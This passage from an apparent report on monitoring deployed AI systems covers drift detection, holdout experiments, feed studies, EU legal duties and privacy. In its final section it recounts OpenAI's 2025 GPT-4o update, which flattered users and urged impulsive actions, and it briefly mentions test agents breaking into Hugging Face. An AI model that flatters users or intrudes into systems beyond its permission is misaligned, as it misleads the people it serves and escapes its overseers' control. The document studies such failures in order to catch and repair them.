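| Average accuracy | Uses weights known from the randomisation | Estimates the weights during a trial period before monitoring starts | Can hide a decline in one group |
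| Accuracy in named groups | Uses known weights and a floor for each group | Estimates the weights, and can leave out groups that nearly always get the same option | Needs data on every group in advance |
| No overconfident risks | Needs no weights | Needs neither weights nor a trial period | Hard to interpret, and a very small group can trigger it |

The weights correct for unequal chances of follow-up. If the hospital in the opening example randomly leaves 50 of its 1,000 flagged patients without follow-up, each flagged patient has a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen, so each chosen patient counts as 20. If 20 of the 50 return, the weighted count is 20 × 20 = 400, which estimates how many of the 1,000 would have returned without any follow-up.

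When clinicians choose, the analyst has to estimate each patient's chance of getting each option from the clinicians' past decisions. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of getting each option, and if the records contain whatever influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. The first condition is more likely to fail when the model is good, because clinicians then follow it almost every time.

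The third criterion avoids weights by comparing each patient's outcome with the predicted risk under the option that patient got. In the opening example, a model that predicts a 40% risk without follow-up and 20% with it is right when 200 of the 1,000 return, so the monitor raises no false alarm. If 250 returned, the true risk with follow-up would be five points higher than predicted, and the monitor should eventually raise an alarm.

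#### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated patients arriving one at a time, with risk changing suddenly by 10 or 20 percentage points at patient 500. The change affected patients either with or without follow-up. It applied to all of them, to a known group making up 40%, or to a group making up 35% that was not specified in the monitor. Each procedure was allowed a 10% chance of raising any false alarm over 4,000 patients and had a tolerance of about two points.

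They also tried a naive monitor that used the raw records. It was the fastest when the change affected everyone, because follow-up had lowered the measured precision before anything went wrong. In other settings it was among the slowest. A hospital that tested it only on changes that affected everyone might conclude that it was the best monitor.

Among the six proper procedures, those that checked for overconfident risk estimates were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Their advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Neither of the other two criteria was always better. Checking named groups helped when the decline occurred in one of them.

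Randomisation sped up detection when the model had become wrong about patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the model had become wrong about patients without follow-up. When clinicians made the choice, they sent more patients home without follow-up, so the unrandomised data contained more of the cases that showed errors about those patients.

The randomised setting still favoured whatever the model recommended. For a patient whose risk would fall by 50 points with follow-up, the simulated clinicians booked an appointment 95% of the time, and the randomisation booked one 73% of the time. Such a patient who got no appointment therefore had a weight of about 21 when clinicians decided and under 4 when the decision was randomised. Large weights make an estimate more variable, so randomisation helped more with the two criteria that use weights.

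Feng and colleagues conclude that, in this case, it is reasonable to check for overconfident risk estimates using clinicians' own choices. The hospital would not need to run an experiment, but it might need to recalibrate the model first, because an alarm can mean that the model was never accurate for some patients.

I would be more cautious about applying that to a real ward.

The simulated clinicians used only information in the records. A real nurse may book an appointment for someone who seems confused or lives alone, and if the records omit those details, patients with follow-up will be sicker than they appear. Random assignment protects against this problem, but not against all others. For example, Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient who already has a high score on file.

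### Holdout groups and their cost

Random assignment creates a holdout group of people whom the organisation keeps off a system or an update so that it can compare them with the rest. In the hospital example, withholding follow-up from 50 flagged patients for this comparison would raise their expected readmissions from 10 to 20.

That holdout would give the hospital about an 80% chance of confirming that follow-up reduces readmissions. A holdout of 25 would lead to only 5 extra readmissions, but the chance would drop to about 50%. Even 50 patients give only a rough estimate. If 20 of them are readmitted, the true rate without follow-up could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%, which is far too imprecise to show whether the model has got slightly worse.

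The argument for a holdout is that the hospital doesn't yet know whether follow-up halves the risk. If follow-up does nothing, withholding it harms nobody, and the nurses could spend their time on something useful. If there are only enough nurses to follow up 950 of 1,000 patients, 50 will go without anyway, and choosing them by lottery helps the hospital learn whether follow-up works, with little or no downside.

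The argument against running the comparison is that the people it harms may not benefit from the answer and may not have agreed to take part. This argument gets stronger as evidence accumulates. A hospital that repeats the comparison every month after a convincing first result causes about 120 extra readmissions a year to confirm what it already knows. The hospital should therefore ask for consent, set a stopping rule in advance, and exclude patients who clearly need help.

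Feng and colleagues mention encouragement designs as another option. The hospital offers everyone an appointment, so nobody loses access to care, but sends reminders to a random half. If reminders raise attendance from 60% to 80%, returns fall only from 28% to 24%. The hospital then needs about 1,900 patients in each half, while a direct comparison needs about 80 in each group, so the answer takes much longer.

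A holdout would keep some users of the invented assistant on the old version. If those users have 50,000 conversations a day, 40 would be harmful, compared with 60 on the new version, so the holdout protects them. If the update had fixed a harm, the holdout would have left them exposed to it.

### Staggered releases and alternating periods

A company that releases an update gradually can often use the people still waiting for it as a comparison group. Suppose the assistant's maker gives the update to a random tenth of users each day. On the fifth day, a news story about a drug recall raises the harm rate by 3 per 10,000 for everyone. Users with the update have a rate of 15 and those still waiting have a rate of 11, so the difference is still 4. Comparing the updated users with last week's baseline of 8 would give a difference of 7, which wrongly includes the 3 caused by the news story.

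The order in which users get the update has to be random. If enthusiasts can ask for it first, the early group will differ from the late one. The comparison ends when the last group gets the update, so a ten-day release is too short to detect a harm that takes two months to develop. Keeping the last tenth of users on the old version for two months, as a holdout group, would help.

Sometimes people can't use different versions at the same time, for example when a ward displays one list of high-risk patients to all its staff. The hospital can then switch the list on and off in randomly chosen weeks. This works when effects fade quickly. In the toy recommender from the first section, a user who has reached an opinion of 0.89 would still average about 0.43 after seven randomly chosen items. An analyst who treated those seven steps as free of the recommender's influence would underestimate its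 effect. Waiting before measuring each period helps, unless the change is permanent.

### Effects that spread between people

Holdouts and person-by-person releases assume that one person's version doesn't affect anyone else. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference.

Suppose a new feed directly raises a user's hostility towards political opponents by 2 points. Friends who have the feed raise it by up to 4 more, in proportion to how many of the user's friends have it, whether or not the user does. If a random half of users get the feed, their hostility rises by 2 + 2 = 4 points, while the holdout group's rises by 2 points through friends. The measured difference is 2 points, but giving the feed to everyone would raise hostility by 6.

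Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and half of them get an AI tool that improves applications. If 70 of the jobs go to people with the tool, their success rate is 14%, compared with 6% for the others, so the tool appears to add 8 percentage points. But once everyone has the tool, there are still only 100 jobs, so the success rate is 10%, the same as before anyone had it.

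Randomising whole communities deals with much of this. In the feed example, if friendships stay within towns, a town where everyone has the new feed would rise by 6 points and a town without it would not rise at all. In practice some friendships cross town boundaries, so the comparison understates the effect.

The price is a loss of precision, because people in the same town resemble each other. The usual correction divides the sample size by

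1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people per town and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between towns. With 20 towns of 1,000 people and ρ = 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so 20,000 people are worth about 1,800 chosen independently. Adding towns improves precision much more than adding people to each town.

### CheckerBoard drift detection

The designs so far compare people. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether a model's predictions are changing the cases that arrive later. The method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, temporarily replaces the predictions with an artificial pattern.

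A simplified loan example shows the idea. Suppose that approving people attracts similar applicants.

1. The bank divides applicants into two income bands. For the first 1,000 applications it approves everyone in the upper band and refuses everyone in the lower one. For the next 1,000 it does the reverse, and it keeps alternating.
2. Within each block, the analyst compares the first 100 applications with the last 100. If approval attracts applicants, the upper band's share might rise from 50% to 60% in the first block and fall back in the second.
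3. After many blocks, a statistical test checks whether the mix of cases shifts in step with the predictions.

A recession could also change the mix of applicants, but that change is unlikely to reverse direction every 1,000 applications. The full method runs the test separately for each class of outcome, such as borrowers who repay and borrowers who default.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Each kind of case had a weight, initially between 0 and 1, that determined how often it appeared. Certain predictions changed that weight by a fixed amount, and this amount is the strength of the feedback. For two of the experiments, the table gives the share of runs in which the method detected feedback.

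| Strength of feedback | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Only one class responds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method detected strong feedback well, but it detected the weakest feedback no more often than it raised false alarms. Across all the experiments, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this promising, but the test used a 1% significance level, which should produce false alarms in about 1% of runs. A rate of 10% suggests that the stated level can't be trusted.

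ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector that detects changes in the incoming data, did better than the new method when paired with a classifier that caused feedback, but it can't distinguish feedback from outside change. DDM, another ordinary drift detector, detects rising errors. It never detected the feedback, because here the feedback could make the classifier more accurate.

The checkerboard also has to control most of the predictions. When a quarter of cases went to a classifier that caused its own feedback, detection fell from 100% to 58%, and when half did, it fell to 4%. The classifier soon pushed the stream into a stable state, with no further change to detect. A monitor therefore has to run this test early, before the stream stabilises.

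Outside changes caused little trouble unless they came more often than the pattern switched. A group of cases that drifted from one band to the other within a block could still produce a false result. The method also assumes that people respond within a block. Someone who hears that a friend got a loan may not apply until months later, after the pattern has reversed many times.

No real dataset with known feedback existed, so Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to three existing datasets. They detected it nearly perfectly in the water-quality and loan data, except at the weakest setting, but failed to detect it in the credit-card data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. The invented assistant's harmful conversations are even rarer, at 0.08%.

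The biggest obstacle is that the method requires giving some wrong predictions on purpose. If both classes are equally common in each band, about 50,000 predictions in a test of 100,000 cases will be wrong. That might be tolerable when a shop is choosing which products to display. It would be indefensible in the hospital and hard to justify in lending, where small random adjustments to scores would do less damage.

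### Experiments on social media feeds

In a large study during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta randomly assigned some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones to test whether the change affected their political views. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

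Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's cooperation. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed.

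Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. They were also more likely to favour Republican policy priorities and less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all these attitudes, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation).

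The accounts people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they went back to a chronological feed. The study is good evidence that the algorithm changed some people's views, but weaker evidence about why the two switches had different effects. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

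The result also means that a holdout group gives a better comparison if its members have never had the feature. Taking a feature away from existing users can show no effect even if introducing it changed them. A company can create a group of people who have never had the feature only before it releases the feature to everyone.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed one kind of content instead of the whole feed. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and labelled a post hostile if it expressed at least four. A browser extension then moved hostile posts down, or inserted extra ones, in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. The experiment lasted ten days in summer 2024,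 and the extension changed the feeds during the last seven.

Reducing hostile posts made people feel 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding them made people feel 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these shifts to about three years of change in American polarisation. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it couldn't show how long the shifts lasted. The 95% confidence interval for the first result is also wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the final survey.

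The two experiments on X are compatible. Switching between X's feeds changes many things besides hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues show that changing enough of the relevant content in a feed can affect hostility, while Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from the algorithm X used in 2023. Platforms can alter their algorithms at any time, so the results may not describe the feed people see now.

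Both experiments assigned feeds to individuals, so they estimate the effect of changing one person's feed while almost everyone else's stays the same. Even the users on a chronological feed saw posts by people whose feeds were algorithmic, and who may have learned to write the kind of posts the algorithm promotes. Changing the feed for a whole country could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the experiments measured. A platform could study this by changing the feed for everyone in randomly chosen cities, although national news and online friendships would still connect people in different cities. Outside researchers can't do this with a browser extension, because only volunteers install it.

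## Independent access, legal duties and privacy

Outside researchers can't change a feed for a whole city, and they usually can't read a company's logs. What monitors can find depends heavily on which records they can access.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about released AI systems into three kinds. Model integration and usage information covers which companies and industries have built a model into their products, and how heavily they use it. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product, as recorded in conversation logs. Impact and incident information covers effects on people and society, including near-misses.

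Different organisations often hold the three kinds. Suppose the maker of the invented assistant also sells its model to a pharmacy chain, which builds its own chat service and runs it on a cloud company's computers. The cloud company can count the requests, but the chain expects it not to read customers' messages. The chain can compare those messages with the prescriptions customers stopped collecting, but it may not know which version of the model gave the advice. If the chain instead downloaded a free model and ran it on its own machines, the model's maker would learn almost nothing about how the chain used it.

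| Monitor | What it can see | Incentives | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Versions, training and the logs of its own products | Wants to fix faults that cost it users, but has reasons to keep bad results private | Life outside the chat window, and customers' products |
| Deploying organisation, such as a hospital | How staff use the system and what happens to patients | Must answer to its patients, but may want to justify the purchase | Training, updates, and the same fault elsewhere |
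| Regulator | Whatever it can require from many companies, plus official statistics | Has a public duty, but limited staff and political masters | Problems it doesn't know to ask about |
| Outside researchers | Public outputs, test accounts, volunteers' data and surveys | Can publish bad news, but need funding and publishable results | Internal records, and people who don't volunteer |

Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead because they can require information from several companies and combine it with other statistics. AI companies could supply totals by region, industry or type of use rather than transcripts, much as payment companies already send aggregated data to Britain's statistics office. But a government has to know enough to ask for the right figures. Stein and colleagues also warn that monitoring paid for by industry can be poor, and that promising companies full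 confidentiality can bring commercial interests into conflict with public safety.

Independence and access tend to conflict. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that outside auditors may lack critical data, while internal auditors may have conflicts of interest. They propose that outsiders examine both how an organisation builds and runs a system and what the system produces, by interviewing everyone from managers to the people affected. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. They don't claim to show that a better process causes less harm.

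### What developers and outsiders publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scored how much detail published evaluations give on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Scores ranged from 0, if a source reported nothing on the topic, to 3, if it gave enough detail for readers to interpret the results. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published later, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. Developers' reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations.

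The method probably exaggerates this gap. A developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out, but the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for the same topics, and accepted only peer-reviewed papers from those searches. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will nearly always contain some detail on the subject. The scores also measure how much a source discloses, so a detailed but badly designed evaluation could score 3.

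Changes within companies are harder to explain this way. Meta published strong bias evaluations for some early models but only vague mentions for its latest one in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. In one of ten interviews, a developer said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

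Outsiders can't fill every gap. They can test a model for bias, but they need the developer to tell them how many people labelled its training data and under what conditions. They also concentrate on prominent models, mostly American, followed by Chinese. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, so their study doesn't show who, if anyone, is measuring population outputs.

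### Test accounts and donated data

Researchers can study a system without its owner's help by creating test accounts and deciding what each one asks or clicks. For example, they could give two sets of accounts identical histories but different stated ages, 15 and 35. A consistent difference between the answers would be due to the stated age. They could also detect the rise in the invented assistant's harmful answers by sending it fixed test prompts about stopping a medicine, like those described earlier.

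They still wouldn't know how many people ask such questions or what those people do next. A scripted account doesn't acquire new opinions or habits, so it can show only how the system responds to a user, not how the user changes in response. A company that recognises test accounts can also block them or treat them differently.

Donated data show what real people saw. Volunteers might download their chat histories for the researchers or install a browser extension, as in Mozilla's YouTube study. Suppose 2,000 of the invented assistant's users each have one conversation a day and donate them all. Of the 60,000 conversations donated each month, about 48 would be harmful in the month before the update and 72 in the month after. The researchers would have about a 60% chance of detecting the rise, or about 87% with 4,000 donors.

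Donors are unlikely to be typical users, so their data are a poor guide to the overall rate of harm, but following the same donors over time can still reveal a change. Researchers can also combine the two methods by sending donated questions, with the donors' permission, from test accounts to every new version. This keeps the questions realistic and constant.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

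In the European Union, some researchers have a legal right to access platform data. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data from these services, both for studying systemic risks such as threats to elections or public health.

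The first route covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their view counts. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can request this data directly from the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.

The second route covers data that isn't public, such as records of what the recommender showed people. It opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data from the platform. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, makes the final decision.

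A platform can't simply refuse a vetted request. It has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request, and it must propose an alternative. It can do this only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. Researchers are in a stronger position than they were under the companies' voluntary programmes, although a dispute over trade secrets can still delay a study.

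The Commission's main enforcement actions of late 2025 concerned the first route. In October it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One breach was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting public data automatically.

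Article 40 won't provide early warning of harm, because researchers need a specific question and time to get approval. It gives them data but doesn't let them assign people to different feeds, so causes are still hard to establish. It covers an AI assistant only if the Commission has designated the assistant or a service that contains it.

### Monitoring plans and serious incidents under the AI Act

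The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor their own "high-risk" systems. These include credit scoring, many uses in hiring and education, and safety components in some regulated products. The Act calls the company that markets the system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

Article 72 requires providers to write a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so that they can check that it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

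Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. As Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* explains, a malfunction or other event counts as serious if it leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
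- serious harm to property or the environment.

The system can cause the outcome indirectly, for example when someone acts on a wrong recommendation. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. A first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that might obscure the cause.

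These rules work better for sudden failures than for gradual harm. Suppose a bank's model begins to refuse slightly more applicants from one ethnic group. No single refusal stands out as an incident, and a bank that never compares refusal rates between groups may not become aware that one has occurred. Article 72 could help if the monitoring plan requires that comparison.

Incidents that involve several systems are another difficulty. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. It describes pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. Article 72 asks providers to analyse such interactions, but a provider can't do this well if the other systems belong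 to its competitors.

#### Which duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter of the Act, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, gives the same date for most AI in regulated products.

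The two articles may not yet bind anyone. They cover only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying those systems. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that are on the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a bank keep using a credit-scoring system released in 2026 without either duty applying, as long as nobody changes its design significantly after 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

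Article 111 doesn't settle whether retraining an adaptive system on new data counts as a significant change in design. If retraining doesn't count, a model could behave very differently after several years and still be exempt.

Official guidance is also incomplete. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaces this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Spain's AI regulator has published its own guides, including one on monitoring plans. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, it recommends automatic alerts and regular tests of accuracy and response time. These checks measure the system's outputs, so a company would have to add its own measures of the effects on people.

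The European Commission's guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. The draft's examples of a possible incident or malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, reported that the Commission expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have been published by October.

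The Omnibus also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large platforms. Providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents to the Office instead of national authorities. The Office can inspect companies, order them to provide access to their systems and require them to keep data, such as transcripts, that they might otherwise delete before investigators can examine it.

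### Reporting by developers of the largest models

The invented assistant probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act just because people ask it about medicines. Its underlying model could still fall under the rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which cover the most capable models. A voluntary EU code of practice sets out how developers can meet those rules, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines for reporting incidents. These include an update that developers must send every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

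California and New York have passed incident-reporting laws for developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones.

| Rules | In effect | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Formally since August 2026 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
| EU code, models with systemic risk | Yes, for companies that sign | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
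| California | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | From January 2027 | 72 hours |

The American laws are narrower and mainly concern events such as the theft of a model, a loss of control over it, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If the invented assistant's harm rate rose from 8 to 12 per 10,000, neither state would require a report, even though 400 more people a day might receive dangerous advice. Under the EU code, a user's serious illness could require a report, but only if the developer learned of the illness and connected it with the model.

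Cyberattacks fit these rules more easily. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the AI Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

### Monitoring as surveillance

To find out whether the invented assistant makes people ill, someone has to search their private conversations about health and perhaps link them to pharmacy records. It is fair to call this surveillance. A classifier that finds dangerous medical advice could, with new instructions, find people planning a strike or seeking an abortion. An employer, an insurer or the police might then want the results.

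Surveillance can also change what people do. Someone who expects a stranger to read his messages may not ask about an embarrassing symptom, so he misses useful advice and the monitoring data is less complete. Measuring political opinions or "distorted" beliefs also requires someone to decide which beliefs are distorted, and that is a dangerous power for a company or a government to have. Most of the people affected don't have the problem that the monitoring is meant to detect. On an ordinary day, the classifier described earlier flags 999 harmless conversations, and reviewers may read some of them.

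The company may store the conversations even if nobody monitors them, so refusing to monitor wouldn't make them private. But searching messages and linking them to medical records is more intrusive than storing them, so monitors still have to justify doing it.

One way to protect privacy is aggregation, in which analysts see only totals or descriptions of groups, as in Anthropic's Clio. This keeps individual messages from the analysts, but software still reads them, and totals can still reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a clinic publishes how many of its patients have stopped a medicine. The figure rises from 16 on Monday to 17 on Tuesday, and the only change is that one patient has joined the clinic. Anyone who knows who joined now knows that this patient stopped the medicine.

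Consent is another protection. Stein and colleagues list donated data as one way to study usage while respecting users' privacy. Consent means more when people can refuse without losing the service, but the data will then leave out those who refuse. Donors also can't consent for other people they mention in their chats, such as a sister whose diagnosis they discussed.

EU law doesn't always rely on consent. The Omnibus lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if the processing is strictly necessary and they apply safeguards. A bank might need such data to tell whether its model treats ethnic groups differently, but it could also misuse them.

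The organisation can also separate roles. For the invented assistant, one team could hold users' names, another could read transcripts with the names removed, and the advertising department could have access to neither. Reviewers could still identify people who describe their town and job, so they need rules against trying to identify anyone, and someone has to check who opened which records.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that developers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Separating these roles makes it easier for someone to challenge a bad decision, but everyone involved may still work for the same managers. Those managers would find it harder to overrule an outside body. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to use information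 from its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act.

### A differential-privacy example

Differential privacy deals with the clinic's problem by adding random noise to a figure before publication. It limits how much the published result can reveal about whether any one person is in the data. For every possible result,

probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. The privacy parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people more. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including someone's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

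If each person has one conversation with the invented assistant, adding or removing a person changes the number of harmful conversations by at most 1. The usual method then draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 10, which has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14.

Suppose the company publishes figures for one region, where the assistant has 20,000 conversations a day. On an ordinary day, 16 of them are harmful, and the published figure could easily be 2 or 30. After the update, the true average rises to 24, but this increase is smaller than the noise. A control chart that detected the change in three or four days from exact counts would need several weeks with the published figures.

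The noise hardly affects the national count of 800. Chance already makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about 28, and the noise increases this only to about 32. A rise to 1,200 would still be obvious on the first day. Differential privacy works well for large populations but hides changes in small groups, including the vulnerable groups that monitors often most want to protect.

A random sample can need much less noise. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 conversations sampled from the whole country, giving each person a 2% chance of being included, and find 16 harmful ones. As long as the sample stays secret, uncertainty about who was included provides most of the protection. Noise with a standard deviation of less than 1 would then achieve ε = 0.1, and the published figure would be almost exact.

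These figures depend on counting each person once. If the daily count could include five harmful conversations from one person, the noise would have to be five times as large. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee. Someone who uses the assistant every day for 30 days appears in 30 daily figures, and the combined ε can reach 3. The limit on the ratio of probabilities then rises from 1.105 to about 20. Publishing one total a month and counting each person at most once would keep ε at 0.1, but outsiders would learn of a sudden change later.

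The noise protects people only from readers of the published figures. The company still has the conversations and the exact counts, so it can run its own alarms without added delay. Access rules and separate roles have to protect users from the company's own staff.

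## Responding to an alarm and testing the arrangement

When an alarm goes off, a company usually has to act before it knows the cause. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful case because the company described both its response and the warning it had overruled before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday they could see that the model was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they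 wanted to keep the service stable.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users.

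OpenAI had good figures but a vague unease about the update, and it went with the figures, which it later called the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the software developer Willison (2025) considers this the company's biggest mistake. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, a kind of rating OpenAI had also used to train the update. But a company that cancelled every release that felt slightly off to someone would release very little. A vague warning could instead trigger a specific test. Engineers could have written a few hundred prompts that invite flattery and compared how the old and new versions responded before deciding.

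OpenAI's explanation changed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second describes several changes, including the use of ratings, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Changes that are acceptable separately can breach a limit together even if their effects simply add up. If three changes to the invented assistant each added 1.5 harmful conversations per 10,000, each would stay under the specification's limit of 4, but together they would add 4.5. Engineers therefore have to test the exact combination they plan to release.

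OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer some users an optional early trial, and publish notes on every update, including its known limitations. It has since published results on related problems, such as the mental-health tests described earlier. Outsiders can't easily check whether testers' doubts have ever stopped a launch, because companies seldom announce updates they decide not to release.

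### From the alarm to the repair

If the invented assistant's chart raises an alarm, the person on duty should first confirm that the data are sound, since a duplicated log file or a change to the classifier could have caused the rise. Reviewers can then read a fresh sample of 1,000 conversations about stopping a medicine. They expect about 80 harmful conversations if the rate has not risen and 120 if it has, so they can treat 100 or more as confirmation. This rule misses a real rise about 2% of the time and confirms a false alarm about 1% of the time. The reading takes 50 hours in total, so eight reviewers could finish in a working day.

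Meanwhile, a doctor should judge how severe the cases are. Stopping insulin can kill within days, so a small rise in advice to stop it is more urgent than a larger rise in advice to stop a mild painkiller. The panel that wrote the specification should set severity levels in advance, with examples, and say which levels justify acting before the fresh sample is complete.

Containment limits the harm while the cause is still unknown, as OpenAI's change to the system prompt did. The assistant's maker could add an instruction to refer anyone who asks about stopping a medicine to a pharmacist. It should log the change as a new version, or analysts will mix conversations from before and after the fix. It should also keep a copy of the faulty version and its records for investigators. Any legal deadline for reporting the incident may already be running.

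To find the cause of an alarm, engineers can send the same test prompts to the old version, the new version, and copies of the new version, each with one change removed. They should release the repaired update to a small share of users first, and reviewers should check it with an indicator that the engineers did not use to make the repair.

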